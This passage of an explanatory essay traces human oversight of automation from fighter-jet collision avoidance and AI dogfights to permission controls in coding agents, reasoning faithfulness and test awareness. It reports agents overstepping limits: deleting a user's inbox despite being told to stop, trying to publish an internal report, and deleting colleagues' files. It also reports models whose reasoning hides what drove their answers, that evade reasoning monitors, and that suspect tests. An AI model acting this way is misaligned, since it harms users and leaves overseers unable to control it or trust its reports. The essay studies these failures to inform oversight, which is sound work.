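| A pilot who reacts in four seconds | 840 m | 1,880 m |

To give the busy pilot enough time, a warning in the shallower dive would have to sound at 840 meters, when an attentive pilot would still have three seconds to spare. Fighter pilots dive at the ground on purpose, so they would hear the warning constantly and might well turn it off. Software that acts by itself can wait until a pilot who intended to pull up would already have done so.

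The designers took this so seriously that they ranked their requirements. The system must first do no harm, then not impede the pilot, and only then avoid collisions. Avoiding collisions came last because pilots would switch off a system that kept disrupting their attack runs.

Waiting also avoids the problem of the pilot over the hillside, because the software does not have to determine whether the pilot is unconscious or flying low on purpose. Querying the pilot first, as McDaniel's rule required, would use up the time in which the software could still save the aircraft. The software can overrule the pilot, but a conscious pilot can override the recovery with a switch on the control stick.

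An unnecessary recovery makes the pilot abandon an attack run, and in combat it could expose the aircraft to enemy fire. But the pilot can usually go around again, whereas Patriot's mistake could not be undone once the interceptor had hit the Tornado.

In 2016 *Aviation Week* published the cockpit video of a student pilot over Arizona who had passed out in a turn at more than eight times the force of gravity. As he dives, his instructor calls on him from another aircraft to recover, and the system then pulls his aircraft out of the dive. By 2019 Lockheed Martin credited the system with saving eight pilots in seven such incidents, and later counts are higher. Counting a "save" requires a judgment about what would otherwise have happened, but there is little doubt when the pilot is unconscious and the aircraft is diving toward the ground.

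Researchers have studied pilots' trust in the system since its introduction. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2016), by Lyons, Ho and colleagues, found that test pilots' trust depended on the lack of nuisance activations, recoveries that resembled what a pilot would do, and training that demonstrated the system's reliability. *Trust of an Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Technology* (2016), a survey of 142 operational pilots that Lyons and Ho also worked on, linked trust to the pilots themselves, what they had learned about the system, and the situation.

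Ho, Sadler and colleagues (2017) interviewed F-16 pilots during the system's first year in the field for *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust*. They found that pilots generally trusted it, and trusted it more over time. They also asked about stories and reputation, which probably matter a lot because most pilots will never need saving and have to judge the system largely by what happened to other pilots. Operators in the pasteurization plant, by contrast, could watch the pump succeed or fail all day.

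### AI in the cockpit with a safety pilot

In 2019 DARPA began the Air Combat Evolution program to find out whether pilots would trust AI in a dogfight. In August 2020, software from a small company, Heron Systems, beat an experienced F-16 pilot five to nothing in a simulator. The software often made head-on gun attacks, which the Air Force forbids in training because the aircraft may collide.

DARPA and the Air Force used the X-62A for real flights. It is an F-16 rebuilt so that its computers can imitate other aircraft or hand control to experimental software. AI first flew it in December 2022. In September 2023, the AI flew the X-62A in practice dogfights against an ordinary F-16 with a human pilot, and the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles an hour. Safety pilots in the X-62A had a switch to disconnect the AI, but DARPA reported that they never had to use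 the switch in the dogfights.

If the aircraft were closing at 1,200 miles an hour, they would have covered the last 2,000 feet in about 1.1 seconds. That is barely longer than the one second McDaniel gives for an attentive pilot, so the switch was a poor defense against a sudden turn at close range. Safety had to depend more on limits set before the flight, such as minimum separation from the other aircraft. The X-62A can also disconnect experimental software automatically when the aircraft's motion exceeds set limits. As on the Autonomous Land Vehicle, one machine overrides another, but here the override returns control to a person.

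DARPA wanted evidence of pilots' trust in the AI beyond their own reports. In a related part of the program, researchers at the University of Iowa fitted a jet trainer with sensors that recorded pilots' physical responses and where they were looking. They reasoned that pilots who trusted the software to fly would focus on managing the wider battle, while those who didn't would keep checking their own aircraft.

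A study by the Army's aviation medicine laboratory, USAARL, gives good reason to measure behavior. It found that aviators' stated trust was not enough to predict their use of automation, and that they complied with the automation more when their workload was higher. The workload effect also makes the Iowa measurements harder to interpret, because a pilot who stops checking the aircraft may just be too busy to look.

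Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, rode in the X-62A in May 2024 while AI flew it. Afterward he told the Associated Press that he had seen enough to trust such software with the decision to launch weapons. He could learn something from the flight about how well the software maneuvered, but much less about whether it could distinguish a Tornado jet from a missile.

The Air Force has since begun converting ordinary F-16s for similar experiments, under a project called VENOM. In 2025 it flew the first two prototypes of a new kind of uncrewed fighter, meant to accompany piloted ones. Because these have no safety pilot on board, the person supervising them will need a data link to stop them. Leighty and Lane had identified this dependence as a weakness of the Army's robot vehicles forty years earlier.

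### What US policy requires

In the late 1980s, Congress settled the question that Senators Tsongas and Biden had put to DARPA's director. Hawley quotes the law, which barred federal money for strategic defenses that could fire on missiles soon after launch "except by affirmative human decision at an appropriate level of authority." He writes that air defense programs have long worked under a similar demand for "positive human control," but that nobody has clearly defined it. In his experience, people were often satisfied if somebody was sitting at the console.

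The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires that these weapons be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." A commander may exercise that judgment in advance, by deciding to switch the weapon on in a particular place against a particular kind of target, so the policy does not require a human to approve each shot.

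The directive generally requires senior officials to approve new autonomous weapons before development and again before fielding. It exempts some human-supervised systems that defend bases or crewed vehicles against attacks too fast or too numerous to handle one at a time. This exemption describes Patriot's automatic mode fairly well.

The directive is more exact about the controls, requiring that trained operators be able to understand them readily, see the system's status, and follow clear procedures to turn its functions on and off. A control that orders a launcher to fire, but that operators could mistake for a preparatory step, would be hard to reconcile with these requirements.

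The United States and China have no comparable written rule. In 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to the White House account of their meeting. That affirmation covers only nuclear weapons, so it would not apply to a system like Patriot.

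## Permission and interruption in today's software agents

Companies that sell software agents for office work have had to design controls similar to those the Pentagon requires for autonomous weapons. A software agent is an AI model that carries out multi-step tasks using computer tools and accounts. Most of the evidence about how people supervise agents comes from programming. A programmer might tell an agent to fix a bug in an online shop. The agent then takes perhaps a hundred actions, including reading and editing files, running tests and installing software, and the programmer needs a way to stop it from deleting the customer records.

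### Five controls and their predecessors

Coding agents generally combine five controls, each with a rough counterpart in the 1980s.

| Control in 2026 | 1980s counterpart | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| List of allowed actions | Permissions set before takeoff | The pilot's list named tasks with known effects, while an agent's may name commands that can do almost anything |
| Request for approval | Advice that waits for the pilot's consent | An agent can wait for hours, but it makes far more requests |
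| Automatic approval | The land vehicle's Reasoning program checking Vision | Reasoning compared measurements, while an agent's checker has to work out what the user meant to allow |
| Restricted workspace | The test track outside Denver | The vehicle needed only the track, while many agents need the files and accounts they could damage |
| Stop control | The deadman switch | A deadman switch normally stops the machine when the person lets go, while an agent carries on after its user has left |

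Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, originally requested approval for every file it wrote and every shell command (a typed instruction to the operating system), according to the company's *Auto mode for Claude Code*. Users could also choose other modes, and the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) lists six, including one that bypasses permission checks. A single mode changes many permissions at once, like the configurations that Krobusek and colleagues proposed for fighter pilots in 1988.

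In August 2026 Anthropic made automatic approval the default on most of its subscription plans. According to its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a second AI model checks the agent's actions and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or directed outside the user's own systems. The agent then looks for another way to do the job or asks the user for permission. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, it goes back to asking for approval. Taylor's contract for releasing chaff could also return decisions to a busy pilot, but a coding agent can usually wait until its user is free.

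Lists of allowed actions can be much broader than they look. A rule that allows any command beginning with "python" lets the agent run any Python program, including one it has just written. A pilot who let the associate release flares had a clearer idea of what he was permitting. By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule for shell commands. Anthropic reports that 43 percent had rules like the Python one and another 5 percent allowed every shell command. Automatic mode sets such rules aside.

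A restricted workspace, or sandbox, limits the damage an agent can do without anyone having to judge the command. When OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, runs in the cloud, it works in an isolated container with network access off by default. A mistake there can ruin the agent's copy of the project but cannot affect the customer database. If the user connects the database so the agent can use it, the sandbox no longer protects it.

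### Rules that nobody wrote down

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) recounts a case in which a safety researcher instructed an agent to "confirm before acting." The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and did not stop when she told it to. Both instructions were in ordinary language, so they depended on the agent's model to interpret and follow them. A stop control that cuts off the agent's access does not depend on the model, although it cannot restore deleted messages.

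Anthropic's own staff nearly had a different kind of accident when an agent that had failed to upload a report to an internal drive tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The automatic checker blocked the attempt. The agent was still trying to complete its task, and presumably no one had told it not to make the report public.

*Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests how well automatic checkers handle rules that users leave out. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files from a range of experiments. The test's answer key permits deleting only the user's own files, but the request doesn't say so. The agent proposes deleting a colleague's files, and the checker approves.

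Across such tasks, the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code approved 54, 93 and 80 percent, respectively, of the actions that went beyond the user's permission, and they also blocked some legitimate ones. Claude Code's checker blocked 11 of 24 forbidden actions and 19 of 52 permitted ones, so it barely distinguished between them. Stronger models did not reliably help. Claude Code approved far fewer forbidden actions with one of them, but only because the model refused to give a verdict and the software treated each refusal as a block.

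In 132 of the 143 forbidden actions, the rule forbidding the action was not in the request or in anything the agent had read. Yang and colleagues then added a sentence or so stating whose files the agent could touch and which kinds. When the checkers judged the same actions again, their error rates fell sharply.

| Checker | Forbidden actions approved, before and after | Permitted actions blocked, before and after |
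|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% → 8% | 42% → 2% |
| Codex | 92% → 20–26% | 10% → 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% → 20% | 29% → 2% |

The "before" figures differ slightly from the first test because the checkers do not always repeat the same verdict. When the agents repeated all 128 tasks with the limits stated, none proposed a forbidden action.

This is good evidence for prearranged authority, which the Pilot's Associate relied on, as long as the user states its limits. But Yang and colleagues wrote the limits from the answer key. A real user would have to think of them beforehand, and the French pilots who spent an hour preparing for each flight still never flew it exactly as planned.

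### What people approve

Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of its permission requests. This does not prove that they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9 percent if only one request in a thousand were dangerous. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans the agent presents before starting work, so they evidently read some of what it shows them.

Anthropic had an outside firm test whether people notice danger, using 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the firm replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17 percent early in a session to about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. The automatic checker blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent.

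The testers caught only six commands that the checker missed, so having both review every command would have stopped 943 instead of 937. A tired second reviewer who sees the same information as the first adds very little.

Anthropic sells the checker, and the test conditions favored it. The testers had little to lose by approving commands because they were working in a test environment, not on their own projects. The commands were also obviously dangerous. Deleting a colleague's old files is harder to recognize as harmful because it looks much like deleting your own, which probably explains why the same product did so much worse in Yang and colleagues' test. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about AI security, accepted that people cannot keep approving actions safely, but pointed out that the checker still missed 11 percent of the harmful actions. He wanted more independent confirmation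 and preferred to keep agents away from data and tools that could cause harm.

Human reviewers fared better in Yan's own experiment. The 113 participants, none with a professional software background, supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of these went beyond what the user requested, such as buying a lounge pass or reading private messages. One group reviewed every action. A second reviewed only the ten that a model referred to them. A third set rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

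| Group | Unrequested actions blocked | Requests per person | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved every action | 60% | 18 | 142 s |
| Model referred doubtful actions | 54% | 10 | 120 s |
| Set rules in advance | 40% | 10.9 | 129 s |

Rules set in advance did worst, mainly because people avoided deciding. They could choose "allow," "ask" or "never" for each kind of action, and chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When the unrequested actions later came up, people approved two thirds of them.

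Several things could explain why Yan's participants caught so much more than Anthropic's testers. They had 18 decisions to make and should have refused more than a third of the actions, so they had reason to stay alert. The requests also described each action in plain language, whereas *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) found that most requests in commercial products show only a raw command on a single line. Yan also used a strict definition of an unrequested action. Of the people who had to approve each action, 88 percent let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which many travelers would consider good service.

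Skill and awareness don't seem to make people more careful either. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote, 61 percent often approved at least one kind of action without a close look, compared with 67 percent of the rest. That difference could easily be chance. Of the developers who knew of a security incident or bad practice involving agents, 70 percent often approved actions this way, compared with 43 percent of those who knew of none. This gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how much the developers used agents.

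Some users stop reviewing altogether. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with the user's review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval for everything, and in 31 the approval request did not show what the command would do to the files.

### How long agents run and who interrupts

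Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records of Claude Code from late 2025 and early 2026, before automatic checking became the default. It measured the length of "turns," the periods from when the agent starts working to when it stops. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months.

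New users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 percent. Yet experienced users also interrupted more, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, and 57 percent of the developers in Wu and colleagues' survey described working that way.

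But turns can vary greatly in length. Suppose new users' turns contain 10 actions and experienced users' turns contain 20. In a thousand actions, new users would interrupt 5 times and experienced users 4.5 times, so experienced users would interrupt slightly less per action despite interrupting more per turn. The study does not give the number of actions per turn for each group.

Most interruptions also have little to do with danger. The most common reason, in 32 percent of cases, was to supply missing technical information or a correction. The next was that the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Wu and colleagues found that 65 percent of developers stepped in when an agent misunderstood the task, and 34 percent when it was about to run a risky command.

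On complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it. This saves the user from watching constantly, but an agent, like the land vehicle, can ask for help only with problems it detects. If it has no indication that a file belongs to someone else, it will carry on. The agent may also give a reason for an action, but that reason may not be true.

### Reliable at which task?

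Calibrated trust is hard to achieve with agents because their reliability varies widely between tasks that the same person might delegate. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports how often agents succeeded at work the company's researchers gave them. The success rate was 79 percent for monitoring training runs, the long computations that produce new models, and 25 percent for writing the code that serves finished models to users.

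Suppose a researcher delegates equal numbers of both tasks, and the agent succeeds 52 percent of the time overall. A researcher who trusts it at that level for both tasks will waste time checking the monitoring and trust the code too much. In Lee and See's terms, this trust has poor resolution.

Wu and colleagues' survey suggests that poor resolution may be common. They asked developers how much autonomy they gave agents in each of 11 activities, such as testing, documentation and planning. Differences between activities explained only 2 percent of the variation in the answers. Differences between developers explained 28 percent, as some trust agents with most things and others with very little. The survey doesn't settle the question, because the remaining 70 percent could partly reflect developers sensibly adjusting for the task, each in their own way.

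Agents' reliability also changes quickly. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents at OpenAI working without help finished 23 percent of tasks that would take a person two to four hours in March 2026, and 46 percent in October. Researchers had also changed which tasks they delegated, so better choices may account for part of the rise. Even so, a user who judged the agents' reliability well in March and learned nothing more about them would have had a badly outdated view by October. F-16 pilots could learn the ground-collision system over several years because its behavior changed little during that time.

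*Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability* (Morris, Altman and colleagues, 2026) proposes publishing profiles of what each model does well and badly. These would help, but users also need a separate figure for how often an agent exceeds its permission while completing a task, for example by deleting a colleague's files along with the old ones it was asked to clear out. Yang and colleagues' results suggest that this rate depends heavily on how the user words the request.

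### One agent and twenty

The table below uses invented numbers to show how review changes as one person supervises more agents. Each agent takes 120 actions an hour, of which 0.5 percent are harmful. A proper review takes 8 seconds and catches 60 percent of harmful actions, which is close to what Yan measured. In the last column, an automatic filter selects one action in ten for the person to review, including 90 percent of the harmful ones.

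| | One agent, every action | Twenty agents, every action | Twenty agents, filtered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actions per hour | 120 | 2,400 | 2,400 |
| Harmful actions per hour | 0.6 | 12 | 12 |
| Actions the person reviews | 120 | 2,400 | 240 |
| Seconds per review | 8 | 1.5 | 8 |
| Review time per hour | 16 min | 60 min | 32 min |
| Share caught of the harmful actions reviewed | 60% | 10% | 60% |
| Harmful actions that go ahead per hour | 0.24 | 10.8 | 5.5 |

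Reviewing everything one agent does is tedious but possible, while properly reviewing the work of twenty would take five hours and twenty minutes for every hour of work. A person who checks every action of all twenty has 1.5 seconds for each and is assumed to miss nearly everything.

The filter halves the damage and saves the reviewer 28 minutes. It might do better, since one in 22 of the actions it selects is harmful instead of one in 200, and people pay more attention when they sometimes find something. But 5.5 harmful actions an hour is still 23 times as many as the single agent caused. To return to 0.24 an hour without more reviewers, the agents would have to propose far fewer harmful actions or work where those actions could do no harm.

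Reviewing the work of four agents would take 64 minutes of every hour, more than one person has. More than two thirds of OpenAI's researchers had at least four agents running at once at the busiest point of an average day. The Army's plan for two people to run a platoon of robots had the same weakness.

### Fewer approvals, or one for every step

Anthropic argues that requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. It considers it more important that people can monitor the agent and intervene. The company has a commercial interest in agents that run for longer, but independent evidence also supports asking for approval where it matters most. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65 percent of developers wanted an agent to check with them before changing critical or security-sensitive code, and 57 percent when instructions were ambiguous. Approving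 a plan is also better than approving a command, because a plan describes the whole job in a form that people can follow.

Many products reduce permission requests by remembering the user's earlier answers. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115, and concluded that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than a real preference. Software that remembers such approvals would then turn decisions made out of fatigue into permanent permissions.

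Yan's results give some support for keeping approval of each step, since the people who saw everything blocked the most. The user is also often the only one who knows the unstated rule. Yang and colleagues' checkers could not know that the agent was permitted to act only on the user's own files, while a user who saw a colleague's name in the request might have stopped it. An automatic checker may also miss the same things the agent does. Qwen Code used the same model for both in that test, and a second opinion of this kind may add little more assurance than the second Patriot battery's report of a missile that wasn't there.

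*The Rise of the AI Co-Pilot* (Sellen and Horvitz, 2023) applies Bainbridge's argument about skill to AI assistants. It recommends keeping people involved in the work and considering whether the AI should monitor the person rather than the reverse. The Pilot's Associate had the same idea in its fifth principle. This idea suits an assistant that helps someone write code, but not an agent that works overnight.

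Approving each step keeps people involved only if they read the requests, and evidence from long coding sessions suggests they often don't. Yan's results support step-by-step approval for short tasks with a few plainly worded requests. For long tasks, an automatic checker with clearly stated limits, in a workspace that contains little worth destroying, looks safer than a tired person. Better placement of the requests isn't enough by itself. In Yan's second group, the model referred all seven unrequested actions to the participants, who approved 46 percent of them. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to live systems.

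### The European oversight duty

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies to design "high-risk" AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them. These include systems used in areas such as hiring, credit and critical infrastructure, and AI safety components in some regulated products. An agent that screens job applicants would probably count as high-risk, while one that fixes websites generally would not. The Act exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it would not apply to a modern Pilot's Associate.

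Under the Act, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, disregard or reverse its output, and halt it in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. Oversight must be proportionate to the risk, the system's autonomy and its setting. The Act does not generally require a person to approve each action.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026 for the listed uses and from August 2027 for products. An amendment called the Digital Omnibus delayed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

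Article 14 is much more specific than anything in DARPA's 1983 plan, and its "safe state" resembles the one in McDaniel's cockpit rules. Designers will have to work out what that state is for an agent halfway through moving a database, because stopping at once could leave half the records in each place. Under the Act, overseers should also remain aware of automation bias. The developers Wu and colleagues studied were well aware of the risks but still approved actions without looking. Article 14 sets no minimum for how many errors an overseer has to catch.

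## What a language model's stated reasons tell its operator

An agent that requests approval for an action can give a reason for it. Suppose it proposes deleting a folder and writes that the folder contains only temporary files. A user who believes this can approve the deletion without opening the folder. But the reason may be false, or true but unrelated to why the agent proposed the deletion.

### Printed rules and generated reasons

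The carrier program described earlier answered "how" questions by printing the rules it had just executed. A rule could be wrong, but the list accurately recorded the program's steps.

A language model has no such list to print. It generates text one word or part of a word at a time, calculating each from all the text so far. Many current models write out their working, called a chain of thought or reasoning trace, before they answer. The answer depends partly on that working, but also on a huge number of internal calculations that never appear as text, so the working may leave out whatever most affected the answer.

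The carrier program could not justify its rule about silent aircraft. A language model can give its operator a fluent paragraph about radios and enemy tactics on request, but it can produce the same paragraph whether or not those considerations led it to label an aircraft hostile.

Written reasoning is *faithful* if it reflects the process that produced the answer. According to Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, a step is faithful only if the model's internal activity encodes what the step describes and that activity helps cause the output. Faithful reasoning can still be bad. If a model picks answer B because the user seems to want B, and writes exactly that, its reasoning is faithful but poor. If it picks B for the same reason but writes a flawless proof instead, its reasoning is unfaithful even though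 B is right.

### Planted hints

A model's internal calculations are hard to interpret, so researchers usually test the faithfulness of its stated reasons from the outside. They add a detail to a question, one likely to change the model's answer, then check whether the written reasoning mentions it.

Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in 2025 with multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. They planted six types of hint pointing to a particular answer, including a suggestion from someone else, a visual pattern and data attached to the question. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the model's reasoning acknowledged it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in only 25 percent of these cases, and the reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model, in 39 percent. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that acknowledged it, so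 readers could not treat length as a sign of candor. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes and reuses the team's design.

Young ran the test on 12 models with published weights, the numbers that determine a model's behavior. Acknowledgment rates ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. They also varied by type of hint. Across all the models, the reasoning acknowledged hints that appealed to consistency only 35.5 percent of the time.

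The difference between 25 and 90 percent matters to an operator. Suppose a hint changes 20 answers in 100, and the reasoning mentions it in a quarter of those 20 cases. That leaves 95 answers with no mention of the hint, of which 15 depended on it. An operator who finds no mention of the hint can therefore lower the estimated chance that it decided the answer only from 20 percent to about 16. If the reasoning mentioned the hint in 90 percent of those 20 cases, only two of the remaining 82 answers, or about 2 percent, would have depended on it.

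The higher rates do not prove that models became more faithful between the two studies, because Young used different models and a different way of judging the text. That judgment is uncertain, since Young's three classification methods gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points on the same 10,276 cases.

Planted hints are also artificial, and a model might handle ordinary questions more faithfully. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without them. One sign is contradictory answers. For example, a model might answer "yes" both when asked whether one river is longer than another and when asked whether it is shorter, giving a different argument each time. At least one of the arguments is wrong, and something other than the arguments may be producing the "yes." Models that wrote out long reasoning were generally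 more faithful, but not entirely so.

Most users see even less than these researchers did. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show users what appear to be summaries of the reasoning. Li and colleagues warn that a summary may drop the hesitations and changes of direction that a reader needs to judge how sure the model was. In a keyword search, Young found acknowledgments of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the reasoning but only 28.6 percent of the final answers. Young interprets this as suppression, though a short answer leaves a lot out anyway. In either case, a user who reads only the answer will usually not learn about the hint.

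### Tasks too hard to do without writing

A model may be able to answer a multiple-choice question without any written working, but harder tasks may require it. A person can multiply 7 by 8 mentally and then write down any justification, but usually needs paper to multiply two six-digit numbers, so the partial products written there are part of the calculation. If a model likewise cannot do a task without writing, its text must contain some of the computation. Li and colleagues cite Emmons and colleagues for this distinction between reasoning as computation and reasoning as rationalization.

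This is the best argument for reading a model's reasoning, but the text could contain the working for a difficult step and still omit why the model chose that approach. The argument also stops applying to a task once models can do it without writing out the steps.

That is happening quickly in mathematics. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models before release, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make monitoring possible were weakening. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems without written working that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The hardest problems any previously tested model could solve this way would take the student about six minutes.

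AISI still considers monitoring useful, especially where misbehavior would require long reasoning. It found some support for this when it told models to leave particular content out of their reasoning. Recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. AISI's figures are for mathematics, and the limit could be quite different for office work or programming.

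Even when the text contains the model's actual reasoning, the reader has to be able to evaluate it. Li and colleagues had three OpenAI models check other models' analyses of security flaws in computer code. The checkers saw the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. For one model's analyses, they matched human reviewers' labels 42 percent of the time, while marking everything "correct" would have matched 53 percent of the time. Across three models, they identified only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses.

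In one case, a model produced a false claim that hidden characters in a piece of text would make a program write past the end of its memory. All three checkers accepted the claim, although the overflow could not happen because every function involved stops reading at the same character. Two human experts agreed with each other moderately well on the same material, so the task was difficult but feasible. The result covers only these checkers and one type of work, but it is a warning for anyone who plans to have one model read another's reasoning for a user.

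Users have little published information about how faithfully a particular product's stated reasons reflect how it reached its answers. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2026) found that no leading developer reported a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. Anthropic and OpenAI published some results but measured faithfulness differently, which makes their models hard to compare.

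### Do explanations help people reject bad advice?

An explanation can be useful without being faithful to how the model reached its answer. A mathematician can check a model's written proof without knowing how the model found it. For someone deciding whether to follow a model's advice, an explanation is useful to the extent that it makes wrong advice easier to reject.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, tested the effect of a language model's explanations on 240 people who had bought or evaluated used cars. Each participant looked at photographs and specifications of 16 cars and decided whether each price was reasonable. The model gave everyone advice, which was right for 12 of the 16 cars, and half of the participants also saw its explanations. Those who saw explanations followed correct advice 74.6 percent of the time, compared with 69.9 percent for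 those who did not. They rejected wrong advice 37.7 percent of the time, compared with 40.0 percent for those without explanations, a difference that could easily be chance.

The explanations improved decisions slightly, but mainly because people agreed with the model more often and the model was usually right. The groups were right in 62 to 67 percent of cases, depending on what they saw. The model alone was right in 75 percent, so participants would have done better by accepting every recommendation. They overruled correct advice more than twice as often as wrong advice.

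Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants separate assessments from the photographs and the specifications. This raised the rate at which people followed correct advice by 4.9 points, but lowered the rate at which they rejected wrong advice by 6.1. With a model that is right 75 percent of the time, the net effect is

0.75 × 4.9 − 0.25 × 6.1 = 2.2 points

in the user's favor. If people reacted the same way to a model that was right half the time, the display would make their decisions worse by 0.6 points. A company could test such a display on an easy task, find that it helps, and then use it on a harder task where it does harm.

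Palod and colleagues studied how people judge a model's answers when they cannot easily check them. The participants, five groups of 25 high school graduates, saw problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, each with a model's answer. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

| What participants saw | Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
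|---|---|---|
| The answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The full written reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| An argument that the answer was right | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that written reasoning persuades people to accept answers whether or not they are correct, but their figures only partly support this. Showing people the full reasoning led them to accept more correct answers but barely changed how many wrong ones they accepted, which is an improvement. The one-sided argument raised both rates, which fits the conclusion better.

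People were least likely to accept a wrong answer when they saw arguments for and against it. This is promising because the arguments gave them a reason to doubt the conclusion, which the carrier program's printout did not. But each group judged only about 100 wrong answers, so the drop in acceptance from 54 to 47 percent could be chance.

The participants were poor judges of how useful the explanations were. They rated the one-sided argument the most helpful for understanding how the model had reached its answer, although a different model had written it afterward. When they found the full reasoning helpful, they judged the answer correct 87 percent of the time, but were right in only 56 percent of those judgments.

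People may also look for errors in what a model's reasoning says and overlook what it leaves out. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed 800 people a model's moral judgment about a pictured situation, along with its reasoning, and planted an error in some versions. Participants noticed 69 percent of contradictions and 66 percent of invented details, but only 39 percent of omissions. These figures somewhat overstate their skill, because 15.5 percent also reported an error when there was none. Participants noticed fewer errors when the reasoning sounded confident.

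Omissions were also the most common error Park and colleagues found in models' ordinary reasoning, and the hint studies measure them. A reader of unfaithful reasoning is worse off than these participants, who could at least compare the text with the picture, because nothing on the screen would reveal that a hint had determined the answer.

Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis, a statistical summary of many experiments, that found the same pattern more generally. AI advice improved people's performance, but adding explanations produced no measurable further improvement. Users can still learn from an explanation, for example which file an agent plans to delete. They can check that kind of claim by opening the file, but they have no similar way to check a claim about the model's motives.

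### When a model suspects a test

If stated reasons are unreliable, an operator can judge a system by its record. The designers of the helicopter associate and of the F-16's ground-collision system both relied on trials to show that their systems deserved trust. The pilots in the 1998 helicopter trials knew they were taking part in a test, but the software could not represent that fact, so its designers could assume it would respond to the same inputs in the same way in a real cockpit.

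Testers can no longer assume that a model doesn't know it is being tested. In December 2026, AISI reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether it behaves as its developers intend, in 96 percent of cases in one set of trials. Chow (2026), in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests*, reported that Chinese models had gone from almost no awareness of tests to nearly the American level within a few months.

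A driving test has a similar weakness. A candidate who stays under the speed limit with an examiner in the car shows that they can, but the examiner learns much less about how they will drive alone. Likewise, a test can show what a model is able to do but be a poor guide to its usual behavior.

A model's suspicion that it is being tested can greatly weaken the evidence from the test. Suppose testers run 1,000 trials and see no serious misbehavior, but in 960 of them the model writes that it suspects a test. If suspicion doesn't change its behavior, the testers can be 95 percent confident that the true rate of serious misbehavior is below about 0.3 percent. But if suspicion could change its behavior, only the other 40 trials are direct evidence of how the model acts when it takes a task to be real, and the testers can only be 95 percent confident that the rate is below about 7 percent. Even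 in some of those 40, the model may have recognized the test without writing so.

The 96 percent figure does not show that suspicion changed the model's behavior, or that the model would behave worse in real use. The model may also have considered whether it was being tested without concluding that it was. AISI's figure does not measure how often the model suspects a test during real work. If it did so just as often there, the trials would be a better guide to its behavior.

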